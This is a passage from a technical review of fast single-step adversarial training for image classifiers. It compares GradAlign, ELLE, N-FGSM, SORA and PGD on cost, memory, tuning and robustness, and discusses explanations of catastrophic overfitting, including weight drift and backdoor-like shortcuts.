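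The ELLE timings do not include PGD-2, and the time for PGD-10 appears only as a bar in a chart. Scaling FGSM's 5.06 minutes by the ratios above gives about 7 to 7.5 minutes for PGD-2 and 23 to 28 minutes for PGD-10. On this hardware, ELLE would then be roughly a minute faster than PGD-2 and take about a quarter as long as PGD-10.

But N-FGSM is also faster than PGD-2. It takes about as long as plain FGSM, and at 8/255 it was slightly more robust than either version of ELLE.

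Teymourian and colleagues measured training time and memory for a PreAct ResNet-18 trained for 30 epochs on PathMNIST with an RTX 4090. SORA added negligible time and memory to single-step training, as expected from its two ordinary gradients. Among the older single-step methods, they report that ELLE and MultiGrad stayed robust but needed substantially more computation or memory. MultiGrad, from 2021, makes three randomly perturbed copies of each batch and changes only the pixel values whose gradient signs agree in all three. It therefore needs three attack gradients and a weight update, or 4 units, one more than PGD-2.

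### The FastAT Benchmark

The benchmark by Pan and Yao compares the training time and memory of FGSM, N-FGSM, GradAlign, ELLE and multi-step PGD training in one codebase. It does not include PGD-2, LLR, CURE, MultiGrad or SORA. Every run lasts 100 epochs with a batch size of 128, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR and a PreAct ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack (AA), total training time in seconds and peak GPU memory in gigabytes, averaged over three seeds.

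| Training method | CIFAR-10, AA | Time | Memory | Tiny ImageNet, AA | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 1,996 | 1.39 | 14.87 ± 3.77% | 8,109 | 4.56 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 1,941 | 1.39 | 18.79% | 8,163 | 4.56 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 2,943 | 2.50 | 18.81% | 19,270 | 8.85 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 5,612 | 2.01 | 17.87% | 35,944 | 6.76 |
| GAT | 49.15% | 2,876 | 1.90 | 11.33% | 14,383 | 6.57 |
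| NuAT | 50.10% | 2,937 | 1.90 | 10.20% | 15,309 | 6.58 |
| PGD | 44.33% | 6,954 | 1.30 | 17.04% | 28,575 | 4.47 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 7,027 | 1.39 | 19.77% | 28,573 | 4.56 |

The last row, PGD with weight averaging, is the fairer multi-step baseline because the single-step methods also average their weights over training. GradAlign looks both faster and more robust than PGD without averaging. Compared with PGD with averaging, it takes 80% of the time on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but is 2.5 points less robust on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 points less robust on CIFAR-100 (25.37% against 26.90%). On Tiny ImageNet, GradAlign is about a quarter slower than PGD and about 2 points less robust.

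Training with GradAlign takes 2.8 times as long as with FGSM on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 times as long on Tiny ImageNet. ELLE takes 1.5 and 2.4 times as long, and PGD takes 3.5 times as long on both. Tiny ImageNet has twice as many training images as CIFAR-10 and four times as many pixels per image, so each epoch requires about eight times as much work. FGSM's training time rose only fourfold, which suggests that the GPU had idle capacity on CIFAR-10. ELLE and GradAlign probably used some of that capacity, and had less of it to use on the larger images. ELLE's factor of 2.4 is close to the 2.5 expected from its pass count, so its low overhead on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to larger images.

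The slowdown from gradient alignment seems to depend on the hardware and implementation as much as on image size. Pan and Yao conclude from the Tiny ImageNet times that gradient alignment becomes prohibitive at larger input resolutions. This is too general, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured roughly the same threefold slowdown with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, whose images are larger still.

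Pan and Yao do not state how many steps their PGD attack takes. If attack steps skip the weight gradients, seven steps would take about 3.4 times as long as FGSM and ten steps 4.6 times, so the measured factor of 3.5 fits seven better. PGD-10 would then be slower than the PGD rows in the table, and GradAlign would compare better with it than with those rows. PGD-2 would compare better with the penalties than those rows do. If it takes 1.4 to 1.5 times as long as FGSM, it would need 2,800 to 3,000 seconds on CIFAR-10, about the same as ELLE, and 11,400 to 12,200 seconds on Tiny ImageNet, well below ELLE's 19,270 and about a third of GradAlign's time.

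Single-step training itself saves compute in this benchmark. LIET, a 2025 method that removes label information during training, reached 49.99% on CIFAR-10 in 2,605 seconds, half a point below PGD with averaged weights and in 37% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet it matched PGD at 19.88% in 40% of the time. Pan and Yao helped design LIET, so an outside replication would be useful, but several methods by other groups come close. FGSM-RS-CS, a 2023 variant of FGSM with a random start that aims for smoother convergence, reached 48.64% on CIFAR-10 in 1,824 seconds.

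None of this saving comes from the linearity penalties. On each of the three datasets, both GradAlign and ELLE are slower and less robust than at least one other method in the benchmark. GAT and NuAT, which penalize changes in the outputs, do better on CIFAR-10, where NuAT comes within half a point of PGD in 42% of PGD's training time. On Tiny ImageNet, however, both score 8 to 10 points below PGD.

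### Memory and batch size

A PGD attack needs no more memory than FGSM, because the software can discard the activations of one step before it starts the next. GradAlign must keep the recorded backward passes, and ELLE needs the activations for four versions of each image when it updates the weights. In the benchmark, GradAlign's peak memory is 45% to 48% higher than FGSM's, and ELLE's is 80% higher on CIFAR-10 and 94% higher on Tiny ImageNet. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list the extra memory as the main limitation of ELLE.

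These percentages probably understate the extra memory needed on large images. If ELLE's extra memory comes entirely from its three additional points, each point takes about 0.37 GB on CIFAR-10 and 1.43 GB on Tiny ImageNet, a ratio of 3.9, which is close to the fourfold difference in pixels. The rest of FGSM's memory does not depend on the number of points. As images grow and activations fill more of the memory, ELLE would approach four times FGSM's requirement and, by the same reasoning, GradAlign would approach about two and a half times.

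When a GPU runs out of memory, the batch size has to be reduced. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained on ImageNet in three stages at different image resolutions, using GPUs with 32 GB of memory. With GradAlign, they cut the batch size from 224 to 180 in the second stage and from 128 to 100 in the third, which increased the number of weight updates per epoch by 24% and 28%. The number of passes per image stays the same, but a GPU may process smaller batches less efficiently, and the original learning rate may no longer suit them.

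Some fast methods without a linearity penalty use far more memory than GradAlign or ELLE. FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from gradient information saved earlier in training, peaked at 18.57 GB on Tiny ImageNet.

### Numerical precision

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained in half precision, which stores numbers in 16 bits rather than 32. This makes each pass faster and reduces its memory use, but does not change the number of passes. They used single precision for testing because rounded gradients can weaken an attack and make a model look more robust than it is.

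Half precision could affect ELLE's penalty more than an ordinary loss because the penalty depends on small differences between losses. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring half-precision numbers are about 0.001 apart. If the squared mixture gap is 0.0001, the gap itself is 0.01, so rounding a loss to half precision could change the gap by several percent. Computing the final loss in single precision avoids some of this error, though the logits may already contain rounding errors.

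Teymourian and colleagues set ELLE's regularization weight λ to 1,000 on every dataset, partly because they found that a much larger λ could make the network's weights overflow.

### The search for λ

A published training time covers one run with λ already chosen. Searching for λ can take more compute than regularized single-step training saves over PGD-10. Two GradAlign runs take a total of 12 units per batch, compared with 11 for one PGD-10 run. For ELLE on CIFAR-10, five runs at 6.29 minutes each take 31 minutes, compared with an estimated 23 to 28 minutes for one PGD-10 run.

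Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried five values of λ for ELLE at every radius on CIFAR-10, which comes to 65 training runs for the 13 radii in their results table. They then tried five values for ELLE-A. The search was worthwhile for them because one λ worked at all radii, and they reused the CIFAR-10 value on CIFAR-100 without a new search. Someone training a single model on a new dataset could start from their recommended range of 4,000 to 20,000, but would still have to check that the model had not collapsed.

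GradAlign's λ is harder to reuse on a new dataset, as its different values for CIFAR-10 and SVHN showed. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried values of 0.01 and 0.1 and chose 0.01 at the two smaller radii.

Teymourian and colleagues include tuning when they judge how fast a method is, which is reasonable because a method that needs a new search for each dataset is not really fast. They used one setting across all datasets for most methods, including λ = 0.2 for GradAlign, but adjusted NuAT and ZeroGrad to the dataset. In a separate grid search, they found no setting for some competing methods that worked well on PathMNIST, while others had settings that worked there but did much worse on CIFAR-10. However, their fixed λ of 1,000 for ELLE is below the recommended range, and ELLE had collapsed at some CIFAR-10 radii with that value. The comparison is therefore better evidence of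 how ELLE performs without tuning than of the best it can do.

The accuracy of multi-step training also depends on its settings. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD-2 with a random start and a step size of ε/2 reached 45.06% robust accuracy. Raising the step size to ε gave 48.07%, and dropping the random start while keeping ε/2 gave 48.43%. With the first settings, PGD-2 would have scored below GradAlign.

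### Epochs and failed runs

Total compute is the number of units per batch multiplied by the number of epochs, and the number of epochs varies more than the units per batch. Thirty epochs of PGD-10 take 330 units for each batch in the training set, while 100 epochs of FGSM take 500 with ELLE and 600 with GradAlign. Comparing a short run of one method with a long run of another can therefore reverse their ranking by compute.

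Training with GradAlign for 30 epochs takes the same compute as 60 epochs of PGD-2 or about 16 epochs of PGD-10. The extra epochs may not help PGD-2, since longer training can reduce test robustness through robust overfitting. Cutting PGD-10 to 16 epochs would probably reduce its accuracy, but these experiments don't show by how much.

Unstable methods also need repeat runs. If one ELLE run in three fails, as Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results suggest, getting a successful run takes 1.5 attempts on average. That raises ELLE's average training time from 2,943 to about 4,400 seconds, still less than PGD's 7,027. Three seeds are too few to estimate the failure rate well, and the failed run had reasonable accuracy under PGD-10, so each run would also need to be tested with AutoAttack.

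### Which radii leave a saving

Single-step training does not collapse at small radii, so it doesn't need a penalty there. This holds up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN. On ImageNet, plain FGSM was also stable up to 6/255 in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs. Adding GradAlign there changed robust accuracy by less than a point at every radius (30.5% against 30.6% at 4/255) and made training about three times slower.

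At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, GradAlign takes about 35% to 45% less time than PGD-10, but it needs twice as many passes as PGD-2 and is no more robust. ELLE may be slightly faster than PGD-2 on small images. N-FGSM is faster than both penalties and at least as robust as either in the 30-epoch experiments. On SVHN at the same radius, PGD-2 is 5 points more robust than GradAlign, so GradAlign is a poor choice there too.

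At a perturbation radius of 16/255, PGD-2 is unreliable, and both penalties train faster than PGD-10. ELLE reduces training time the most, by roughly three quarters, but its robust accuracy is well below PGD-10's. In 30-epoch training, N-FGSM again does better than either penalty and uses less compute.

A penalty is most justified where N-FGSM also fails. In the 200-epoch runs, N-FGSM collapsed at large radii on CIFAR-10 and already at 8/255 on SVHN, while ELLE remained stable with 1.2 to 2.4 times the compute of FGSM, compared with the 4.6 to 5.5 times that PGD-10 would need. At the largest CIFAR-10 radii, though, even PGD-10 models are so weak that the saving has little practical value. PathMNIST at 8/255 is a more useful case because the radius is commonly used and N-FGSM kept only 1.90% robust accuracy. SORA reached 35.54% there with two ordinary gradients per batch and no penalty.

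## Where the penalties fail and whether linearity is necessary

### ImageNet at small radii

Plain FGSM training does not collapse on ImageNet at the usual small radii, so a penalty has no collapse to prevent there. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared FGSM training with and without GradAlign on ImageNet under PGD-50-10. At 2/255, robust accuracy was 41.4% with the penalty and 42.1% without it. At 4/255, it was 30.5% with and 30.6% without.

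On ImageNet at 6/255, only FGSM with a random start collapsed. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the random start increased the radius at which training works. The ImageNet result also doesn't fit the explanation that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation, because a shorter perturbation should be at least as safe. The result may be due to chance, since some runs collapse and others survive near the radius where collapse begins. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' experiments, plain FGSM collapsed on ImageNet at 8/255, so any need for a penalty probably begins around there.

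### Datasets outside the usual benchmarks

The original papers tuned GradAlign and ELLE mainly on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Teymourian and colleagues tested whether fast methods still work on a wider range of datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, ImageNet-100 (100 ImageNet classes at 224 × 224 pixels), PathMNIST and TissueMNIST (small greyscale images of kidney cells). Their networks included several convolutional designs and a small vision transformer. The radius was 8/255 except on TissueMNIST, where they lowered it to 3/255 to keep the changes to the images hard to see.

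With one setting per method, GradAlign collapsed less often than plain FGSM but still collapsed, especially on datasets that earlier papers had not used. N-FGSM was competitive on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but weak on PathMNIST. ELLE stayed robust on a wider range of datasets but was less accurate than SORA. Teymourian and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the two medical datasets to their fine textures, similar-looking classes and uneven class sizes.

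The AutoAttack results on two of the harder datasets show how far a method's ranking can change:

| PreAct ResNet-18, 8/255 | Clean, PathMNIST | AutoAttack, PathMNIST | Clean, ImageNet-100 | AutoAttack, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

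On ImageNet-100, N-FGSM and the AAER penalty both prevent the collapse and come within about 3 points of SORA's robust accuracy, but their clean accuracy is 8 to 9 points lower. Both methods fail on PathMNIST.

NuAT is weak on datasets with many classes. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it reached 14.41% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, compared with 25.37% for GradAlign, 24.86% for N-FGSM and 21.21% for ELLE. Pan found the same weakness in a related method. Its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 11.20% to about 26% when the weight of the nuclear norm was reduced from 4 to 1.

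### Whether one setting can work everywhere

Teymourian and colleagues claim that no single setting of the earlier methods works on every dataset. They tested this by searching over settings on PathMNIST and repeating some of the runs on CIFAR-10. The figures below are clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-10.

| Method and setting | Clean, PathMNIST | PGD-10, PathMNIST | Clean, CIFAR-10 | PGD-10, CIFAR-10 |
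|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign, λ = 0.2 | 45.71% | 0.78% | – | – |
| GradAlign, λ = 0.8 | 73.26% | 8.65% | – | – |
| N-FGSM, step ε | 74.86% | 18.84% | 79.05% | 48.73% |
| N-FGSM, step ε/2 | 85.16% | 37.08% | 86.57% | 39.84% |
| ELLE, λ = 1,000 | 79.80% | 40.52% | 83.74% | 45.10% |
| ELLE, λ = 4,000 | 83.52% | 43.08% | 81.12% | 44.27% |
| ELLE, λ = 20,000 | 70.04% | 38.82% | 73.52% | 39.52% |
| SORA | 84.69% | 45.56% | 79.90% | 48.64% |

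The claim holds for N-FGSM. Halving its step size doubles its robust accuracy on PathMNIST but lowers it by 9 points on CIFAR-10. Its PathMNIST results may be too high, because the default model had 18.84% accuracy under PGD-10 but 1.90% under AutoAttack.

The evidence against ELLE is weaker. Setting λ = 4,000 gives accuracy within about a point of ELLE's best PGD-10 result on both CIFAR-10 and PathMNIST, although Teymourian and colleagues say that no setting suits both. Abad Rocamora and colleagues had already recommended values from 4,000 upwards. At λ = 4,000, ELLE is 2.5 points behind SORA on PathMNIST and 4.4 behind on CIFAR-10, so its problem is lower accuracy more than the lack of a common setting.

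GradAlign failed on PathMNIST at all five values of λ from 0.2 to 1.0. Teymourian and colleagues take this as a sign of limits deeper than poor tuning, but they didn't try large enough values to establish that. On SVHN, where FGSM training is also fragile, Andriushchenko and Flammarion used λ = 2.5 at the same radius. The PathMNIST test also added the penalty to FGSM with a random start, whereas the original method uses plain FGSM. Two of the five runs ended near 10% clean accuracy, about chance for nine classes. Catastrophic overfitting usually leaves clean accuracy much higher, so something else may have gone wrong in those runs.

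SORA had an advantage in this comparison because its developers chose two of its three constants on PathMNIST, while the competing methods' default settings came from other datasets.

GradAlign and ELLE can also do worse than PGD-10 training when attacks are larger than those used in training. Teymourian and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and attacked them with PGD at other radii. At 3/255, GradAlign had 71.61% accuracy and ELLE 71.35%, slightly above the 70.50% for PGD-10 training. At 17/255, they had 10.49% and 7.96%, compared with 16.96% for PGD-10 training and about 14% for both N-FGSM and SORA. One plausible reason is that GradAlign and ELLE measure linearity only inside the training box, while N-FGSM and SORA also train on points outside it.

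### Whether a robust network needs a linear loss

Catastrophic overfitting always involves some loss of linearity, because FGSM finds the worst perturbation when the gradients in the box are aligned. It is less clear whether a network can lose linearity and remain robust.

Sivashankar and Selvam (2022), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, tested whether preventing catastrophic overfitting requires local linearity. They trained a small network of two convolutional and three fully connected layers on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 16/255, and measured gradient alignment and PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 test images. Without a penalty, robust accuracy kept rising after gradient alignment had fallen considerably. Between epochs 20 and 60, robust accuracy dropped and then recovered, although alignment was almost 0. With GradAlign, alignment stayed high and robust accuracy did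 not drop. They concluded that high linearity is probably sufficient to prevent catastrophic overfitting but not necessary.

They also tried a penalty that pushes the weight matrices of the fully connected layers towards orthogonality, so that each roughly preserves the lengths of the vectors it multiplies. Orthogonality and gradient alignment tended to rise and fall together, but the penalty did not stop alignment from falling, and robust accuracy still dropped before recovering. GradAlign also increased orthogonality, although it was not designed to.

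This is weak evidence that linearity is unnecessary. The network is far smaller than a ResNet-18, and its robustness did not fall when alignment fell, whereas the robustness of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's larger network did. The test also relied on PGD-10, which can miss a collapse. Pan found one collapsed checkpoint with 43.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images and 7.5% under AutoAttack. Gradient masking would also produce high PGD-10 accuracy with alignment near 0.

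SORA provides better evidence, because Teymourian and colleagues also tested it with AutoAttack. On PathMNIST, SORA adjusted its attack step throughout training, so the loss was often clearly curved along the attack, but the model kept 35.54% robust accuracy. Apparently, a network can become robust without a nearly linear loss if the attack stops before the loss peaks along its path.

On CIFAR-10, SORA almost never shortened its step, which implies that the loss stayed fairly linear along the attack even though the training objective did not penalize curvature. When its step is not shortened, SORA differs little from N-FGSM, which also uses a random start without clipping, so N-FGSM probably keeps the loss nearly linear too while it works. If so, N-FGSM's success on CIFAR-10 is evidence that a penalty is unnecessary there, but not that linearity is unnecessary.

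Certified training computes bounds on the network's outputs that hold for every point in the box and trains the network to make those bounds favorable. De Palma and colleagues found in 2024 that a certified-training method tuned for the purpose can also prevent catastrophic overfitting in single-step training. The method probably makes the loss more linear too, because the bounds for a ReLU network tend to be tighter when fewer units can switch on or off inside the box. If none can switch, the logits are exactly linear there.

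Changing the norm that limits the attack could help in a different way, by reducing the linearization error. An attack limited to a Euclidean length of 0.5 has a squared length of at most 0.25, compared with about 3.0 at a corner of the 8/255 box on CIFAR-10, so the same curvature causes a much smaller error. Teymourian and colleagues trained a version of SORA for this limit and reached 53.72% accuracy under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10. They reported no fixed-step method for comparison, so this result does not show that the norm itself prevented a collapse.

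High alignment does not guarantee robustness, at least when alignment is measured with a short attack. In one collapsed run, Pan found that the training attack and PGD-10 still had a cosine similarity of 0.854. Accuracy was 59.2% under PGD-10 on validation images but only 25.6% under 50-step PGD on test images. Pan suggests that the network had memorized the validation distribution. Gradient masking is a simpler explanation, because the two accuracies come from attacks of different lengths. If misleading gradients push FGSM and PGD-10 in similar directions, the cosine is high even though neither attack finds the worst perturbation.

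### Weight drift

Pan attributes catastrophic overfitting to the path the weights take during training, and criticizes earlier remedies for acting only on the attack or the loss. Pan trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 and, every 100 batches, saved both the current weights and their exponential moving average, in which each new batch counts for 0.05%. During catastrophic overfitting, the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10.

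Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. For the checkpoints saved after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69–77% of its starting value along this line, while the training loss never varied by more than 7.5%.

Because the loss is nearly flat in that direction, gradient descent does very little to bring the weights back. Pan argues that random training noise makes the weights drift into the collapsed region, and that averaging cancels most of this drift. Pan proposes a guard that measures PGD-10 accuracy on validation images after each epoch and resets the weights to their average if accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best value.

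Pan added the guard to a method that combines NuAT's nuclear norm with a squared distance between clean and attacked logits. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the guard, and none collapsed with it. AutoAttack accuracy with the guard averaged 50.45%, compared with 47.99% for GradAlign in the benchmark. Resetting one run at a fixed epoch, without checking its accuracy, worked almost as well, so the benefit seems to come from the reset itself. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet the guard was never triggered, so the good results there (27.15% and 20.47%) came from the output penalties.

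Four runs are too few to show that the guard is reliable. Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

The theory also fits poorly with plain FGSM training, where Pan measured the drift. Pan acknowledges that the drift there has a consistent direction and eventually pulls the average along, so the guard reached only 38.34%, about the same as averaged weights alone. The average stays robust during the collapse partly because it moves slowly, covering less than 4% of the distance to the new weights in the 75 batches that a collapse takes. Slowness is not the full explanation, though, because the average never collapsed in 7 of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark.

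Much of Pan's evidence is compatible with the linearity account. The training loss is flat along the path because Pan measures it with FGSM, which no longer finds the worst perturbation. The loss under a stronger attack would rise as robust accuracy fell. Pan also found that the cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, so the single-step attack was already getting worse while the network was still robust.

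A linearity penalty can also provide the force against collapse that the unpenalized loss lacks. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's collapsing run, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. With GradAlign at λ = 0.2, that drop would add 0.18 to the training loss, so the loss would no longer be nearly flat along the path to the collapsed weights. Neither this argument nor the linearity account explains why the weights move toward collapse in the first place.

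Pan's results raise a problem for penalties averaged over a batch, because the average could hide images that fail early. About 16% of the images that were robust at first lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image did. The healthy network tended to classify these images by a small margin.

### Shortcuts that resemble backdoors

In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images so that the model learns to associate it with a particular class. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that FGSM perturbations can act like weak triggers, which the network learns to recognize through a separate pathway. This would explain how the network can classify FGSM examples correctly while failing on other attacks.

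Zhao and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from networks trained on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. The sign patterns that FGSM produces differ between classes before the collapse and overlap almost completely afterwards, which they interpret as evidence that the separate pathway controls the gradient. They also claim that the perturbations contain a pattern specific to each class. To test this, they kept a running average of the sign pattern for each class and added a term to the training objective that pushes new perturbations away from it. With this term, FGSM with a random start reached 21.00% accuracy under 50 PGD steps, compared with 0.00% without it.

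These two findings are in tension because perturbations that overlap across classes can carry little information about the class. Zhao and colleagues respond that the class pattern is only a small part of the perturbation. The added term is also hard to interpret. As printed, it depends on the sign of the gradient, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so it could not change the weights. If the code uses the gradient itself, the term is another penalty on input gradients, and its success would not necessarily show that triggers exist.

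Their evidence from the weights is more direct. Collapsed networks have some weights far from the average size in their layer. Zhao and colleagues penalize these outliers with a factor of e^(r − 10), where r is a weight's distance from the layer's mean absolute weight, divided by that mean. The factor is about 0.007 at r = 5 and 7.4 at r = 12, so the penalty barely affects ordinary weights. They applied it to FGSM with a random start and to FGSM-MEP, a 2022 method that starts each attack from perturbations saved in earlier epochs. The table gives results for the final weights, with three runs per method.

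| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Clean | AutoAttack | Stable runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 80.80% | 0.00% | 0 of 3 |
| FGSM, random start + outlier penalty | 74.84% | 15.70% | 3 of 3 |
| FGSM-MEP | 82.37% | 0.00% | 0 of 3 |
| FGSM-MEP + outlier penalty | 65.33% | 22.21% | 3 of 3 |
| GradAlign | 70.86% | 0.00% | 0 of 3 |
| NuAT | 75.29% | 18.06% | 3 of 3 |

Ordinary weight regularization, which penalizes the squared size of every weight, did not prevent the collapse. Clipping the outliers helped but left training unstable.

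GradAlign's failure in all three runs conflicts with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results at the same radius, where it reached 28.88% accuracy under PGD-50-10. Regularization strength and training length could both explain the difference, as GradAlign also collapsed at 16/255 in Abad Rocamora and colleagues' 200-epoch runs. GradAlign's best checkpoint before the collapse had 17.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly more than the outlier penalty achieved with a random start. These runs show that GradAlign can fail to keep gradients aligned, but not that a network with aligned gradients can collapse.

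The backdoor and linearity accounts may describe the same change in the network. A pathway that responds to the FGSM pattern but stays inactive on clean images makes the loss nonlinear between clean and FGSM images. Large weights could produce such a response. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network, the noise-amplifying filter grew much larger than the others when training collapsed. Measuring gradient alignment in networks trained with the outlier penalty would help tell the accounts apart. If those networks stayed robust with low alignment, that would be much stronger evidence against the need for linearity than the five-layer experiment.

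Zhao and colleagues also tested the outlier penalty on "unlearnable" data, in which small perturbations tied to each class cause a network to ignore the images' real content. With perturbations of 4/255, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 17.50% to 86.71%, about the same as adversarial training. At 8/255, accuracy with the penalty reached only 46.57%. They explain that a network can learn strong patterns without developing outlier weights, so the absence of outliers does not rule out a shortcut.

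Pan's analysis of the weights also raises doubts about a separate pathway. In one collapsed network, Pan identified the groups of weights that accounted for most of the change and reset them to their healthy values. PGD-10 accuracy on validation images rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, while it had been 40.9% before the collapse. This suggests that the damage is spread across the network, although resetting whole groups of weights is a coarser test than targeting individual outliers.
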